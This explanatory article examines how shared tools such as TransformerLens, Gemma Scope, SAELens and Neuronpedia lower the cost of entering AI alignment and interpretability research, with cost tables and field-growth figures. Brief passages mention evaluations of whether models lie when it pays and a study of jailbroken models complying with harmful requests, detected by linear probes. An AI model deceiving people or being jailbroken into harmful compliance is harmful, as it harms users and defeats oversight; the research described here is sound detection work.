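# Shared open-source tools and the cost of entering AI alignment research agendas

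## What a shared tool changes in the cost of a research project

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems act as people intend, and on finding out when they do not. It is more a collection of separate projects with a common concern than a single field. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a series of annual surveys, sorts the work into about 70 agendas. An agenda is a line of research with a shared problem and shared methods that several people or groups pursue. The boundaries are rough. According to the accompanying *Methodology*, similar aims, similar methods, or the same leaders and collaborators can be enough to make an agenda, and one paper may belong to several.

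Alignment research agendas differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred. Arb Research estimates that over 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by further training, and that three work on the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents and of what it would mean for two of them to be aligned. Agendas of intermediate size include reverse engineering of neural networks (100 to 200 people) and developmental interpretability (10 to 50), which studies how structure forms inside a network during training. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, so only the order of magnitude deserves much trust. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the entire technical field at about 600 people, but this total isn't comparable with Arb Research's figures because it covers teams that work full-time on safety,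 while Arb Research includes the staff at AI companies who tune models before release.

An agenda is crowded when it has so many researchers that one more would add less there than elsewhere. It is neglected when it gets less effort than its importance and tractability warrant. Both definitions depend on a judgement of the agenda's value, so a head count isn't enough to tell whether either applies. Three people may be far too few for the learning-theoretic agenda or, if its critics are right, about enough.

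### What researchers need from a model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus simple arithmetic that combines them with a piece of text to produce more text. Training sets the weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that anyone who has the model can see every weight and activation. But nobody knows what most of these numbers mean.

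Researchers also need access to the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machine, and read or alter its activations. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders usually send in text and get text back.

Model evaluations can often be done using only the text that goes into and comes out of a model. They test what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write working malware or whether it lies when lying is to its advantage. The difficulty is drawing conclusions from a small sample of the situations a model might meet.

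Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by reverse-engineering its internal computation, so it requires access to the model's internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, then test the proposal. By its standard, researchers understand how a network makes its decisions when knowledge of the mechanism lets them predict the network's behaviour or do something useful, such as control it better. Nanda studied the weights of a small network that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and found that it used Fourier transforms, which is not how a person would do it.

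### Five things a newcomer pays for

Entry cost is what a newcomer must spend before producing a first useful result in a research agenda. It has five parts: engineering, computing, access to a suitable model, know-how, and finding a question whose answer the researcher could recognise.

An experiment that Nanda described to 80,000 Hours shows what each of them involves. The team wanted to know what happens inside a model when a user gets around its refusals with a cleverly worded prompt, called a "jailbreak". The models complied with the harmful requests, but a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects one chosen property from a model's activations, could still detect that the requests were harmful.

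A graduate student who wants to try something similar first needs code that runs the model, saves the activations at a chosen layer and matches them to the right prompts. The student also needs computing time to run thousands of prompts, and a model whose activations are open to inspection and which is capable enough for the question to make sense. Which models are suitable depends on the agenda. Developmental interpretability, for example, needs snapshots from throughout training, not just the final weights.

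Know-how is harder to budget for. Nanda's team tested its methods on jailbreaks that were not in the training data, because a probe that detects only the jailbreaks it was trained on is nearly useless. A newcomer who doesn't know to do this can get an excellent score without finding out whether the probe works on new jailbreaks. Supervisors teach this kind of know-how, but each has time for only a few students.

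The last item is the easiest to overlook. In the probe experiment, the researchers know beforehand which prompts are harmful, so they can recognise a right answer. This is harder in reverse engineering, where an explanation of what a component does can be plausible but wrong, which is why Sharkey and colleagues make testing a separate step. In the most theoretical agendas, it may be unclear for years whether a definition was the right one. Arb Research acknowledges that its review mostly captures work on problems where one could already write a paper. Agendas in which good questions are hard to find therefore look smaller in such surveys than they are, and newcomers who pick a topic from the list will tend to miss them.

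### How one payment spreads over many users

Some of these costs come once per project, and others recur with every experiment. Researchers write the code to read activations and learn the pitfalls once, but every run takes machine time, as well as researcher time to set it up and examine the output. Sharing a tool helps most with the one-time costs.

Suppose the code for a project takes 60 working days to write, and the project then needs 20 experiments at one day each (these numbers are invented). A researcher working alone spends 80 days. If someone publishes the code and N people use it, the writing time averages 60/N days per user, and each user also spends, say, three days learning the code.

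| Users (N) | Share of the code, F/N | Learning the tool | Experiments | Days per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (own code) | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 30 | 3 | 20 | 53 |
| 30 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 3 | 20 | 23.6 |

Most of the savings come while the number of users is still small. Going from 30 users to 100 saves each of them less than a day and a half, because by then learning and experiments take up nearly all of the time. Only a tool that shortens each experiment can bring the total below 23 days, however many people use it.

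The table overstates the savings from sharing because it leaves out the extra work of writing code for other people, which includes documentation, bug fixes and support for models the builder never meant to study. If the public version takes 120 days to build instead of 60, two users would spend an average of 63 days each before running any experiments, compared with 60 if each had written their own. Sharing would save time only with three or more users, so in an agenda with three people, all of them would have to use the tool.

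The builder, or the builder's funder, covers all of F, so the only tool-related work left for newcomers is learning to use it, and they don't take on a share F/N of building it. For them, the project takes 23 days instead of 80. A student with a twelve-week summer, or 60 working days, could not have done the project before and now has time for two. A shared tool can therefore bring in people who otherwise could not have done the work, as well as speed up those who were coming anyway.

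### Libraries, artefacts and access

Shared tools differ in which of the five items they cut. A code library mainly cuts engineering. Examples include TransformerLens, which is used to look inside language models, and evaluation harnesses, which run tests on models, score the answers and log the results in a standard way. Good documentation and worked examples also cut some of the know-how cost.

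Publishing the results of a large computation saves other researchers from repeating it. For example, Google DeepMind trained the feature dictionaries in Gemma Scope and released them for free. A feature dictionary is a large set of learned directions in a model's activations, only a few of which are active on any given input. Researchers can use it to split the activations into parts and try to name them.

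Shared access to models lowers the cost of gaining access to a suitable one. The National Deep Inference Fabric runs very large models on its own hardware and lets outside researchers experiment on them remotely. F/N fits this case less well. A thousand people can copy a library or a set of dictionaries without interfering with each other, but an hour of machine time used by one researcher is unavailable to everyone else. The set-up cost is spread over the users, but the running cost grows with their number and needs continued funding.

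None of these directly supplies a question with a recognisable answer, though lists of open problems come closer. The review by Sharkey and colleagues is one such list, and Arb Research's entry on capability evaluations includes a post listing more than a hundred concrete projects. These lists are easy to copy, but whoever writes one must already know the agenda well.

A shared tool helps only if it reduces whatever is holding people back. The learning-theoretic agenda needs little code and hardly any computing, so halving its engineering work would save very little. A newcomer's time goes into the mathematics and into working out what would count as progress.

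### Two claims, and what could tell them apart from fashion

One argument for shared tools is that they open up neglected research directions. Where a high one-off cost has kept people out of a worthwhile line of work, a tool that covers that cost once for everyone lets them in. The three-user break-even point above suggests that even a tiny agenda could justify a tool.

A rival claim is that tools draw people into agendas that are already popular. Builders who want users will find them where many researchers already work, and newcomers will go where they can get a first result quickly. Both claims can hold for the same tool if it opens a direction in its first year and crowds it by the third. Whether the field benefits depends on what the entrants would otherwise have done. A researcher who arrives from outside alignment is probably a gain, but one who leaves a neglected agenda for a busy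 one may be a loss, even though the busy agenda's paper count rises by the same amount.

Before crediting either claim, we need to rule out that the topic was becoming popular anyway. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract, and found 34 on AI safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. The count rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, so any tool released in 2023 came just before a more than threefold rise, whether or not it contributed.

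Such a series is easy to misread, as interpretability shows. Based on Silva's shares, papers on interpreting and understanding models rose from 19 in 2020 to roughly 417 in 2025, while their share of all safety papers fell from 56% to 33%. (The 2020 share is uncertain because it rests on only 34 papers.) The rise in papers is therefore weak evidence that tools released in those years helped. The falling share does not show that the tools had no effect, since it might have fallen further without them.

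Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents and goals are, went from about 6 papers to about 8 in the same period. Silva left out workshop papers and did not cover blog posts. Arb Research's list of agent foundations work includes many blog posts, so conference counts understate this agenda more than most.

The obvious test of whether a tool mattered is whether entry rose after its release by more than the existing trend would predict. That trend is steep. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical staff grew by 21% a year. This is probably too low, because the analysis counts each organisation at its present size in every year since its founding, which inflates the early years. Even a rise above the trend would be weak evidence on its own, because people tend to build tools for subjects that are already growing quickly.

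A comparison group gives a better estimate of a tool's effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agenda with a new tool goes from 20 papers a year to 60 while a similar agenda without one goes from 20 to 50. Rising interest would then account for 30 of the 40 extra papers, and the tool for perhaps 10. This works only if the two agendas would have grown equally without the tool. The estimate is also too high if the tool drew people from the comparison agenda, because the gap then counts each of them twice, as a gain for one agenda and a loss for the other. A sharper comparison stays within one agenda, for instance between models with published artefacts and similar models without them.

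Usage figures don't show whom a shared tool brought into an agenda, since people who would have come anyway will also download a convenient library. But a tool that lowers a particular barrier should bring in the people whom that barrier kept out. Free access to very large models, for example, should lead to new work from universities without large computing clusters. If the new papers come mostly from well-equipped laboratories, something else probably prompted them. The entrants' previous publications matter as much, because they show whether a newcomer is new to alignment or has moved from another alignment agenda.

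## TransformerLens: a code library for looking inside language models

By 2021 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had a team trying to reverse-engineer language models with a tool it had written itself. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains why the team needed it. Their experiments involved reading activations at any layer of a model, or switching off one component to see what changed. On a small model, a researcher could do this in a notebook (a page of code that runs piece by piece) using PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks. This method stopped working on Anthropic's larger models, which ran across several machines.

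Garcon ran the model on a server and named each place inside it that a researcher might care about. Anyone on the team could attach a short function to a named place to save the numbers passing through or replace them. The team came to use Garcon for nearly all its interpretability work, even on models small enough not to need it, because having the model already loaded on a server shortened the wait for a new experiment's first graph. Garcon was only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied heavily on Anthropic's other software, so other labs couldn't simply run it, though they could copy the idea.

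Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Garcon article, then left Anthropic to do independent research without a comparable tool. In the README (the introductory page) of TransformerLens, he recalls getting "extremely frustrated" with the open-source tools. There was good software for using and training models, but very little for studying their internals. He wrote a library called EasyTransformer, later renamed TransformerLens, and modelled its core features on Garcon. He wanted people outside the big companies to be able to join the field, and told them that "you don't need large models or tons of compute". He wrote that many open problems would fit in a Colab notebook, which runs in a web browser on Google's machines.

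### Hook points, caching and editing

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and other components process each token's list separately. Each layer adds its results to the list, and this running total is called the residual stream. Finally, the model uses the last token's list to give each possible next token a score, called a logit, which is higher for more likely tokens.

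TransformerLens puts a hook point at every activation in this process, a named spot where a researcher can attach a function. The function receives the activation and can return a replacement, which the model uses for the rest of its computation. Researchers mostly need two commands. One runs the model on a text and stores (caches) all the activations under their names. The other runs the model with the researcher's functions attached and detaches them afterwards.

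TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* shows both on GPT-2 small, a model with twelve layers of twelve heads each that OpenAI released in 2019. The simplest edit sets one head in the first layer to zero. On a sample sentence the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rises from 3.999 to 4.117, so that head was helping a little. (The text beside the code names head 7, but the code switches off head 8.)

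A second exercise reads activations without changing any. It looks for induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern it has already seen. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in an article, an induction head at the next "Michael" attends to the "Jordan" that followed the first one. The notebook's code feeds the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. Since the tokens are random, the model can predict the second half well only by copying the first. An induction head will attend exactly 49 places back, so the code averages each head's attention at that distance. Head 5 in layer 5 scores extremely highly.

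### Activation patching, step by step

Reading activations shows what information is present but not whether the model uses it. Researchers test this with activation patching. They run the model on two nearly identical prompts that call for different answers, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes.

The notebook applies this to a small grammatical task. In the clean prompt, John and Mary have gone to the store and Mary is giving some milk to someone. The sentence stops just before the recipient's name, so the right continuation is "John". In the corrupted prompt, John gives the milk, so the right continuation is "Mary". The metric for both prompts is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary" at the last token. It is 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one, so the model gets both right.

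The code then does the following:

1. It runs the clean prompt and caches every activation.
2. It runs the corrupted prompt, but at the start of one chosen layer it overwrites the residual stream of one chosen token with the cached clean version.
3. It lets the model finish and computes the metric again.
4. It rescales the result so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery of the clean answer:

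score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for every layer and every token, about 200 runs in all.

The denominator is 4.276 + 2.738 = 7.014. A patch that moved the metric to 0.769, halfway between the values from the two runs, would score 0.5.

The prompts differ only in the giver's name, so patching that token before the first layer turns the corrupted run into the clean one. The score there must therefore be 1, which a beginner can use to check the code. In the early layers, patching matters only at the giver's name. Later the effect jumps to the final token because, according to the notebook, heads in layers 7 and 8 move the information there, where the model uses it to choose a name. This locates the information for one pair of sentences, but it doesn't explain what the heads compute, and other sentences might give different results. Redwood Research,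 an AI safety lab, needed a full paper to work out the circuit behind the same task.

In his notebook, Nanda credits the technique to a 2022 paper on editing facts in models, but Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024) traces it to two papers from 2020. So the library made an existing method easy to use.

In TransformerLens, the experiment takes a command to load the model, a run that caches activations, a three-line function and a double loop. A researcher could also load GPT-2 from HuggingFace, the company that hosts most open-weight models and publishes the code to run them, and attach functions directly with PyTorch's own hooks. They would first have to find the layers, which HuggingFace's code names differently in GPT-2 and Meta's Llama models. They would then write functions to save and overwrite activations, and remove each one after use. Someone fluent in PyTorch might need a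 few dozen lines for this, so TransformerLens doesn't save much work on a single experiment.

TransformerLens saves even more work for researchers who go on to examine other parts of a model. An ordinary PyTorch hook gives access to a module's inputs and outputs, but an attention pattern is computed partway through a module. TransformerLens gives that pattern its own named hook point. Researchers who work directly on HuggingFace code are also exposed to changes in it. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes an update after which Llama and Qwen layers returned an array instead of a tuple containing that array. Code written to take the first item of the tuple would now take the first prompt in the array, without an error message. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

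### How many people use it

TransformerLens had 1,418 stars (users' bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub) and 90 contributors in September 2024, according to *transformer-lens*, the security company Snyk's page on the package. In 2025, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali wrote in a comment on Manifund, a site where charitable projects raise money, that over 500 public code repositories relied on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR. DepScope's package-tracking page, *transformer_lens*, listed 19,775 downloads a week on 17 April 2026. The number of people downloading it is certainly much smaller, since automated systems reinstall a package every time they test code that needs it.

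The README has a gallery of eight papers and posts that used the library, and Nanda is an author of five. The gallery is old and was never a complete list, but it suggests that the early output came largely from Nanda's circle. The later repositories point to a wider group.

TransformerLens is probably most firmly established in teaching. Callum McDougall used it to write the interpretability tutorials for ARENA, a training course for alignment researchers. The tutorials include exercises, solutions and code to copy, and McDougall called the library invaluable in creating the course. ARENA's students learn TransformerLens whether or not they would have chosen it, so some of its uptake comes from the course.

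### Did the library make the field grow?

Mechanistic interpretability has grown since 2022. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched Scopus, an index of academic publications, for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. AI research as a whole grew much more slowly over the same years. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted 8,733 main-track papers at five large AI conferences in 2022 and 14,399 in 2024, a 1.6-fold rise.

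Part of the increase comes from changes in where people published and what they called their work. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most mechanistic interpretability research before mid-2023 appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. When these researchers began submitting to conferences, the count rose even if they were doing the same kind of work as before. Researchers from an older community, who had been presenting work on the insides of language models at linguistics-oriented conferences since about 2016, also adopted the fashionable name. The Scopus figures are also far too low. They add up to 35 publications in three years, while Nanda reported in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* in August 2025 that he had supervised more than 30 papers in about three years through a single training programme.

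That programme, MATS, is one of the rival explanations for the growth. It pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and Saphra and Wiegreffe say it has been a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. In 2025 Nanda said he had mentored 50 junior researchers, and MATS's *Neel Nanda* page later listed the number of his MATS scholars as about 60. Charities associated with effective altruism also gave millions of dollars in grants for this kind of research. Another explanation is that many entrants came because they thought advanced AI might be catastrophic and that understanding models would help.

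Anthropic's papers may also have drawn researchers to this work. The company published its mathematical framework for transformers, the design behind modern language models, on the same day as the Garcon article, and its work on induction heads followed in 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that the rest of the field often takes up Anthropic's topics, citing the rush of follow-up papers after its 2023 results with sparse autoencoders. If Anthropic's papers set the topics, TransformerLens made it easier for researchers to pursue an interest they already had.

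The library is hardest to separate from Nanda's other work from the same period. Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, interviewed Nanda in February 2023 and listed TransformerLens alongside a getting-started guide, video walkthroughs of papers, a long explainer of terms, and Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability* describes how one newcomer turned the problem list into a spreadsheet so that people could sort by difficulty, find collaborators and avoid duplicating work.

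Together, these resources came close to removing all five entry costs. The library reduced the engineering work, the tutorials taught the know-how, and the list supplied questions. GPT-2's weights were already public, and a model that small needs little computing. McDougall's exercises would be much longer without the library, and a beginner with the library but no exercises wouldn't know what to try. If the growth needed both, removing either would have prevented most of it, so it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the credit.

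At the time, mechanistic interpretability was small enough to count as neglected by its advocates' standards. Nanda told Filan that researchers understood only three circuits in real language models well, and that he wanted at least twenty. According to the README, problems usually remained unsolved because too few people were working on them. Mechanistic interpretability in 2022 is therefore a fairly good example of tools and teaching helping to open a research direction, though how much the library itself contributed is unknown.

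The package left out some know-how. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that popular guides often begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so many newcomers never encountered the earlier work. Researchers who had done that work complained publicly that newcomers were reinventing it. They had a practical reason to object, because the older literature had already found that, without proper comparisons, many methods of probing a model seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network.

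### The price of one common design

TransformerLens made code portable by running every supported model through one implementation of the transformer. A contributor who wanted to add a new family of models had to map it into that implementation and check that it still behaved like the original. An experiment written for GPT-2 would then run on any supported model with hardly any changes. The library also rearranged the weights on loading to try to make the internal numbers easier to interpret.

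*FlexModel* (2023), which presents a tool for models spread over many machines, made an early criticism of TransformerLens: models must be re-engineered to fit it, and it offered little support for distributed work. Dumas added that rebuilt models can differ slightly in their numbers from the originals and can't use speed-ups written for a particular architecture. Both critics were presenting other tools and so had a reason to find fault, but Bryce Meyer, who took over as TransformerLens's maintainer in 2024, agreed with them in *TransformerLens 2.0*. He had spoken with about a dozen people in the community, and missing models were among their most common complaints. Contributors were often unsure how to add a model, and making its logits match HuggingFace's was also difficult.

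The design also made some kinds of models easier to study than others. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores in training to push a language model towards answers that people prefer, so reward models are an obvious subject for alignment researchers. But TransformerLens assumes that a model ends by giving a logit to every word in a vocabulary, and a reward model doesn't. *reward-lens* (2026) gives this as the reason for starting from HuggingFace's code instead. Researchers who wanted to study reward models still had to do a good part of the original engineering work.

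This must have discouraged some researchers from moving beyond small models, although cheap computing and tutorials built around GPT-2 small also encouraged them to stay. The reliance on small models has lasted. *CircuitKIT*, released in July 2026, packages thirteen algorithms for finding circuits. It tests six of them across several families of models but validates the other seven only on GPT-2, using the John-and-Mary task.

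### TransformerBridge

In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) identified adding new models as the biggest difficulty with earlier versions. Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, added TransformerBridge, which wraps HuggingFace's model without changing it. For each architecture, a contributor writes an adapter that records where the embedding, attention and other standard parts sit in HuggingFace's code. The bridge then attaches uniformly named hook points to those parts. Researchers still cache and edit activations with the same commands.

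At launch the bridge covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, while version 2.0 had covered roughly two dozen families. These counts include models that users can load, and the project publishes a separate record of which ones it has verified end to end. Support for Mamba, a non-transformer design, was still experimental.

According to the TransformerLens migration guide, most users who move to the bridge only need to change the import and the loading command, plus add one line if they want the same numbers as before. The bridge no longer rearranges the weights on loading, so an analysis that relied on the rearranged form will give different results without that line.

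The change did less for very large models because the bridge launched without the old loading command's option to spread a model over several graphics processors. Larson hoped to solve this within three months. *CircuitKIT* still loaded its models through version 2.18 that July, with support for version 3 planned.

Version 3.0 also makes it possible to test how much the library influences research. If missing support held people back, papers on the architectures added in April 2026 should now increase faster than papers on those already supported. This comparison could mislead, though, because the newly supported models tend to be newer, and researchers would have turned to them anyway.

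### Who keeps it running

TransformerLens has needed work ever since it was built, mostly because new models keep appearing. The table in the previous section doesn't count this maintenance. Nanda moved on to Google DeepMind, and Joseph Bloom was looking after the library by early 2024, when he asked Meyer to take over. Meyer began part time that April. In the first month, he and about 20 contributors merged some 30 proposed changes, many of which had waited a long time for a reply. He also narrowed the library's scope by moving its sparse autoencoder code to SAELens, Bloom's separate library.

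Meyer was a software engineer with nearly 15 years' experience and, by his own account, not a researcher. That is probably the right background for the job, but it left the work without the usual academic sources of support. In 2025 he asked Manifund for $10,000 to spend two months on what became TransformerBridge, plus $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. A total of $30,000 would have kept Meyer on the project for the rest of the year. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, funded the two months. Nanda disclosed that he had created the library and that several of his own projects would benefit.

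The $30,000 comes to about $60 for each of the roughly 500 repositories that depended on the library. It is hard to think of a cheaper way to support that many projects, yet raising the first part of the money took an appeal and a personal recommendation. McDougall, commenting on the same page, called this kind of maintenance neglected and difficult. Meyer later reported that full-time development had funding to the end of 2025.

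He then needed to step back, and Jonah Larson, a software engineer and former colleague, became the main maintainer in February 2026. Larson has since been building a tool that would have Claude draft the adapter for a new architecture from its HuggingFace identifier, and he eventually aims to automate the job entirely.

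## Gemma Scope: feature dictionaries trained once and given away

TransformerLens lets a researcher read any activation in a supported model, but the activations are thousands of unlabelled numbers. Models mix many concepts into the same numbers, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated subjects. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one way to separate the concepts. Training good SAEs for every layer of a model cost more than most researchers outside industry could pay. In July 2024 Google DeepMind released SAEs for every layer of two of its own open-weight models, free of charge.

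### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that takes one activation x, a list of n numbers, and tries to rebuild it from a few parts. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write this as two steps. The encoder turns x into a much longer list f(x) of M numbers, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of x:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

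x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the constants b. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activations, and the matching entry of f(x) is the amount of that direction to add. Researchers call each direction a latent or, more loosely, a feature, and the columns together form the feature dictionary. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives the sizes for one of Google DeepMind's SAEs, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. In that SAE, n is 3,584 and M is 131,072, but only about 81 features are active on a typical token.

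The SAE keeps most features at zero because training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the number of non-zero entries in f(x), so using one more feature lowers the loss only if it cuts the squared error by more than λ. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction of x. With no penalty, the SAE could spread x over thousands of features, and the list of active features would be no easier to read than the original numbers.

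The function σ decides which features count as active. Early SAEs used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and a penalty on the sum of the entries (the L1 norm) instead of their number. That penalty also pushes down the strength of features that ought to be active. Google DeepMind's SAEs use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

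With a threshold of 1, an input of 0.9 becomes 0 and an input of 3 stays 3. The penalty is the same whether an active feature has strength 1.1 or 30, so the SAE can determine whether a feature is present without distorting its strength. But a tiny change in the threshold usually leaves the number of active features unchanged, so ordinary training provides no signal about which way to adjust it. The team therefore used an approximate gradient to train the threshold.

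An SAE learns its features without labels, so researchers work out what each one means afterwards by reading the passages where it is active. One feature in Google DeepMind's release post, *Gemma Scope* (2024), is active on "socks" in "knock their socks off" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head", so it apparently has to do with idioms. It is unsettled whether such features are the concepts the model itself uses, and Lieberum and colleagues list this as an open problem.

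### What was in the release

The 31 July 2024 release covered Gemma 2 2B and 9B (roughly 2 and 9 billion parameters) and a few layers of the 27B model. In every layer of the two smaller models, the team trained SAEs at three places: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the component that processes each token separately), and the residual stream. The table lists the main SAEs. The last two columns are calculated by multiplying values from the others.

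| Model | Features per SAE | Where | Training tokens | SAEs | Features in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B (26 layers) | 16,384 | All layers, 3 places | 4 billion | 78 | 1.3 million |
| 2B | 65,536 | All layers, 3 places | 8 billion | 78 | 5.1 million |
| 9B (42 layers) | 16,384 | All layers, 3 places | 4 billion | 126 | 2.1 million |
| 9B | 131,072 | All layers, 3 places | 8 billion | 126 | 16.5 million |
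| 2B and 9B | About 1 million | 3 layers each, residual stream | 16 billion | 6 | 6.3 million |
| 27B | 131,072 | 3 layers, residual stream | 8 billion | 3 | 0.4 million |

The columns add up to 417 SAEs and about 32 million features, consistent with Google DeepMind's "more than 400" and "more than 30 million", though many of the features probably overlap. The team trained most of these SAEs at several values of λ, so the release contains over 2,000 files.

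Gemma Scope also included SAEs for the chat version of the 9B model, among other extras. SAEs trained on the original model disturbed the chat model's predictions almost as little as those trained on the chat model itself, so researchers could use one set for both.

### What it cost

Lieberum and colleagues report that Gemma Scope took over 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The release post puts the same work at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting one part of that model's preparation.

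The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (PiB) of activations to disk. The sum for one layer and one place in the 9B model is short:

8,000,000,000 tokens × 3,584 numbers × 4 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A tebibyte (TiB) is about 1.1 × 10¹² bytes, so this is 104 TiB, close to the paper's figure of about 100. The same calculation for all 126 places in the 9B model and all 78 in the 2B model gives roughly 18 PiB, compared with the paper's 17. The longer runs, the 27B model and a reserve of spare tokens account for the rest.

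The team stored the activations because it wanted to retrain SAEs with different settings, and it calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth of generating them again. Training a single SAE on the 9B model at full speed requires reading more than 1 GiB of data a second, so the team wrote a server that let several training jobs share each read.

Training one SAE takes much less compute than training the whole suite. A 131,072-feature SAE took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations on eight of Google's TPU chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. Most of the suite's compute went to training hundreds of SAEs and running the language model to produce the activations they were trained on.

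### What a dollar buys

A lot of SAE research doesn't need anything on this scale. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of training SAEs by training over 200 of them, all on one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B and the even smaller Pythia-160M. The team estimated that a small run costs about a dollar, including generating the activations. Such a run trains six SAEs, each with 16,384 features and a different level of sparsity, on Gemma 2 2B activations from 200 million tokens.

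The narrowest SAEs in Gemma Scope were trained on 20 times as many tokens, and the 2B model has 78 places to train them. If the cost rises in proportion, a six-level suite of narrow SAEs for the whole 2B model would cost about $1,560. This is a very rough estimate, and it leaves out the researcher's time, which would cost more. Still, it suggests that a university group could have paid for the narrow dictionaries on the 2B model, and that the wide dictionaries on the 9B model were the part of Gemma Scope it could not easily have replaced.

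Using the cheap runs, Karvonen and colleagues found something the expensive ones had missed, which was that SAEs with better scores on the usual measures, sparsity and reconstruction error, were not reliably more useful. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, scored slightly worse on those measures but was much better at keeping separate concepts in separate features. Google DeepMind used it in its next release.

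The full suite matters for studying how layers work together, such as when following one feature through the model. Lieberum and colleagues trained on every layer because they thought it essential for circuit analysis, which traces a computation from one layer to the next. A few layers are enough for steering a model's behaviour or finding the features linked to one trait.

### Making the files usable

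Newcomers can do little with the Gemma Scope weights without code to load them. SAELens, the library that Bloom started and that took over TransformerLens's SAE code, provides that code. Decode Research's documentation, *SAELens*, shows how to load a Gemma Scope SAE with one command that names the release, the layer and the number of features. The researcher then passes in activations from TransformerLens, HuggingFace or any other PyTorch code and gets back the active features. SAELens also trains new SAEs, so it is useful to researchers doing low-cost training runs.

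The features in a loaded dictionary have no names. Looking at every feature in a 131,072-feature dictionary for one minute each would take a person about 2,200 hours, more than a working year. Neuronpedia, a public website, does much of this work in advance. For each feature, it shows the passages that activate it most, the words it makes more likely and, in most cases, an explanation written by a language model. Visitors can search the features, test them on their own text, or strengthen one and see how the model's answer changes. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* says this takes "no setup and no GPU" (a graphics processor, the usual hardware for running models).

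Neuronpedia began in summer 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Its founder, Lin (2025), recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it was for a while a game in which players wrote over 10,000 explanations for neurons. Lin dropped the game in early 2024, on Bloom's advice, to build services for researchers. When Lin published the code on 31 March 2025, the site held data on 11 models, with more than 60 million features and more than 50 million explanations. The main Gemma Scope SAEs alone could account for about half of those features.

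The explanations are written by a model and need checking. In a common test, a model gets a shuffled set of passages and has to pick those in which the feature is active, using only the explanation.

### Tracing circuits with the released parts

Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope as a complete suite to support circuit analysis, but that work was slow to appear. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) observed in *circuit-tracer* that much research used SAEs and similar dictionaries, but little of it joined the features into circuits. Such research was scarce because the tools for finding, displaying and testing circuits were complicated and spread over several libraries.

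Their library, which Anthropic announced on 29 May 2025 in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, does all three. It relies on transcoders. An SAE uses a few features to reproduce an activation at one point, while a transcoder uses a few features to predict an MLP's output from its input. With transcoders, if the researcher fixes the attention patterns and a few other quantities at their values on the prompt, each feature's input becomes a weighted sum of the earlier features' activations. The library can then calculate exactly how much each feature contributes to each later one and draw the result as a graph, from the words of the prompt to the predicted next word.

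Tracing needs a transcoder for every MLP in the model. Gemma Scope includes a set for Gemma 2 2B, and the library uses it. In one test, Hanna and colleagues gave the model the start of a Spanish sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays. The graph showed separate features for basketball and for Spanish. When they set the Spanish features to minus two times their normal strength, the model continued in English.

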